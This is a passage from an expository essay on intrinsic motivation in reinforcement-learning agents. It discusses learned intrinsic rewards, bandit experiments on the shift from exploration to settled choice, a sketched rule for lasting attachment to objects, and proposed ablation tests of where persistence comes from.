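Evolution has given animals some lasting values without any instruction, and researchers have imitated this process by training agents over many simulated lifetimes. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020), the reward function is a neural network that takes the agent's whole history as input. A new agent learns from this reward in each lifetime. Between the agent's updates, an outer training process adjusts the network to maximize the task reward that agents earn over their lifetimes.

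In one of Zheng and colleagues' test worlds, a hidden goal stays in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and moves before the next lifetime. A good reward has to make the agent search unvisited places until it finds the goal, then return to it for the rest of its lifetime. They report that their learned rewards captured knowledge of both exploring and exploiting. The rewards also worked for other kinds of learning agent and when the effects of actions changed. So one intrinsic reward can lead an agent from curiosity to a settled pursuit, but here the outer process shaped the reward to do this because settling earned more task reward.

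Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues (2024), in *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?*, found a similar transition. Their agent made 100 choices per lifetime among ten options with different payoffs. One part learned the payoffs afresh in each lifetime. The other, an intrinsic part trained over 500,000 lifetimes, received only a record of the agent's choices. The agent gave the two parts equal weight. The intrinsic part spread its choices widely at first and then settled on one option, while standard exploration bonuses kept favouring exploration. When the same option had a far higher payoff than the others in every lifetime, the intrinsic part favoured it from the first step, which Sandbrink and colleagues compare to innate attraction.

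The agent earned 87.7 per lifetime in the basic task, compared with 72.9 for the better of two standard methods. But the size of this advantage is uncertain, because the paper gives a standard error of 25.9 for the first figure, which is far too large to be consistent with its own significance test. The change in behaviour is more useful, because it shows that a motive without access to rewards can last to the end of a lifetime, though a lifetime of 100 choices is short. Because this motive follows the agent's past choices, it might also settle on a mediocre option that the agent happened to choose often early on.

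Some people seem to come to value an object because of what they have learned from it, but neither design lets an agent do this within one life. A designer could try this by giving each object a permanent value in proportion to the learning progress it has yielded. If the ball has yielded 6 bits and each bit adds 0.05, the robot would earn a reward of 0.3 from every later encounter with the ball. Unlike an ordinary value estimate, this value would not fall once the ball stopped yielding bits, because it is based on past learning. This is only a sketch, and an obvious flaw is that a robot that met a complicated but useless toy early on could remain attached to it for life.

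### Whether the drive or the addition does the work

One could find out where the persistence comes from by removing parts of each design. Judging from the formulas and rules, the following should happen, though nobody has yet shown it by experiment:

| Design | Without the knowledge-dependent part | Without the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Gershman's rule with a weight on value | Keeps choosing the nearest goal | Moves on from every goal it masters |
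| Learning progress with a commitment rule | Finishes its goals, but needs another way to choose them | Drops a goal when another becomes more attractive |
| Curiosity with a battery need | Recharges, and otherwise has nothing to do | Explores until its battery is flat |
| Curiosity with a supplied purpose | Keeps returning to the blue cube, but probably learns less about it | Treats the blue cube like the others |

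In each case, the persistence depends on the addition. Empowerment, however, keeps its target without one, so a drive can sustain a pursuit by itself if learning doesn't exhaust it.

The 0.16 that remains after learning under Gershman's extended rule comes from the term αV, which doesn't contain the agent's estimate. The part that does contain the estimate has fallen to zero. This holds whether a designer calls the formula a drive plus an addition or, as one reasonably could, a single drive.

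The knowledge-dependent part can still determine what the agent persists in. Two robots with the same commitment rule could spend years on different projects because one happened to make early progress with cubes and the other with plants. In the sketch of a permanent value, learning progress also determines how strong the attachment is. Curiosity has the least influence when the user supplies the purpose, because the user has already chosen the blue cube.

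Cartoni and colleagues' arm would be convenient for testing this. An experimenter could start it at random positions and train it until the novelty reward had almost disappeared, then switch off the two rewards for the blue cube in half of the runs, continue training, and record how much time each arm spent with each cube. If the arms without those rewards drifted away from the blue cube, the rewards had been keeping them near it. If they stayed, a test like the one with the heavy door would help show whether they valued the cube or had formed a habit.
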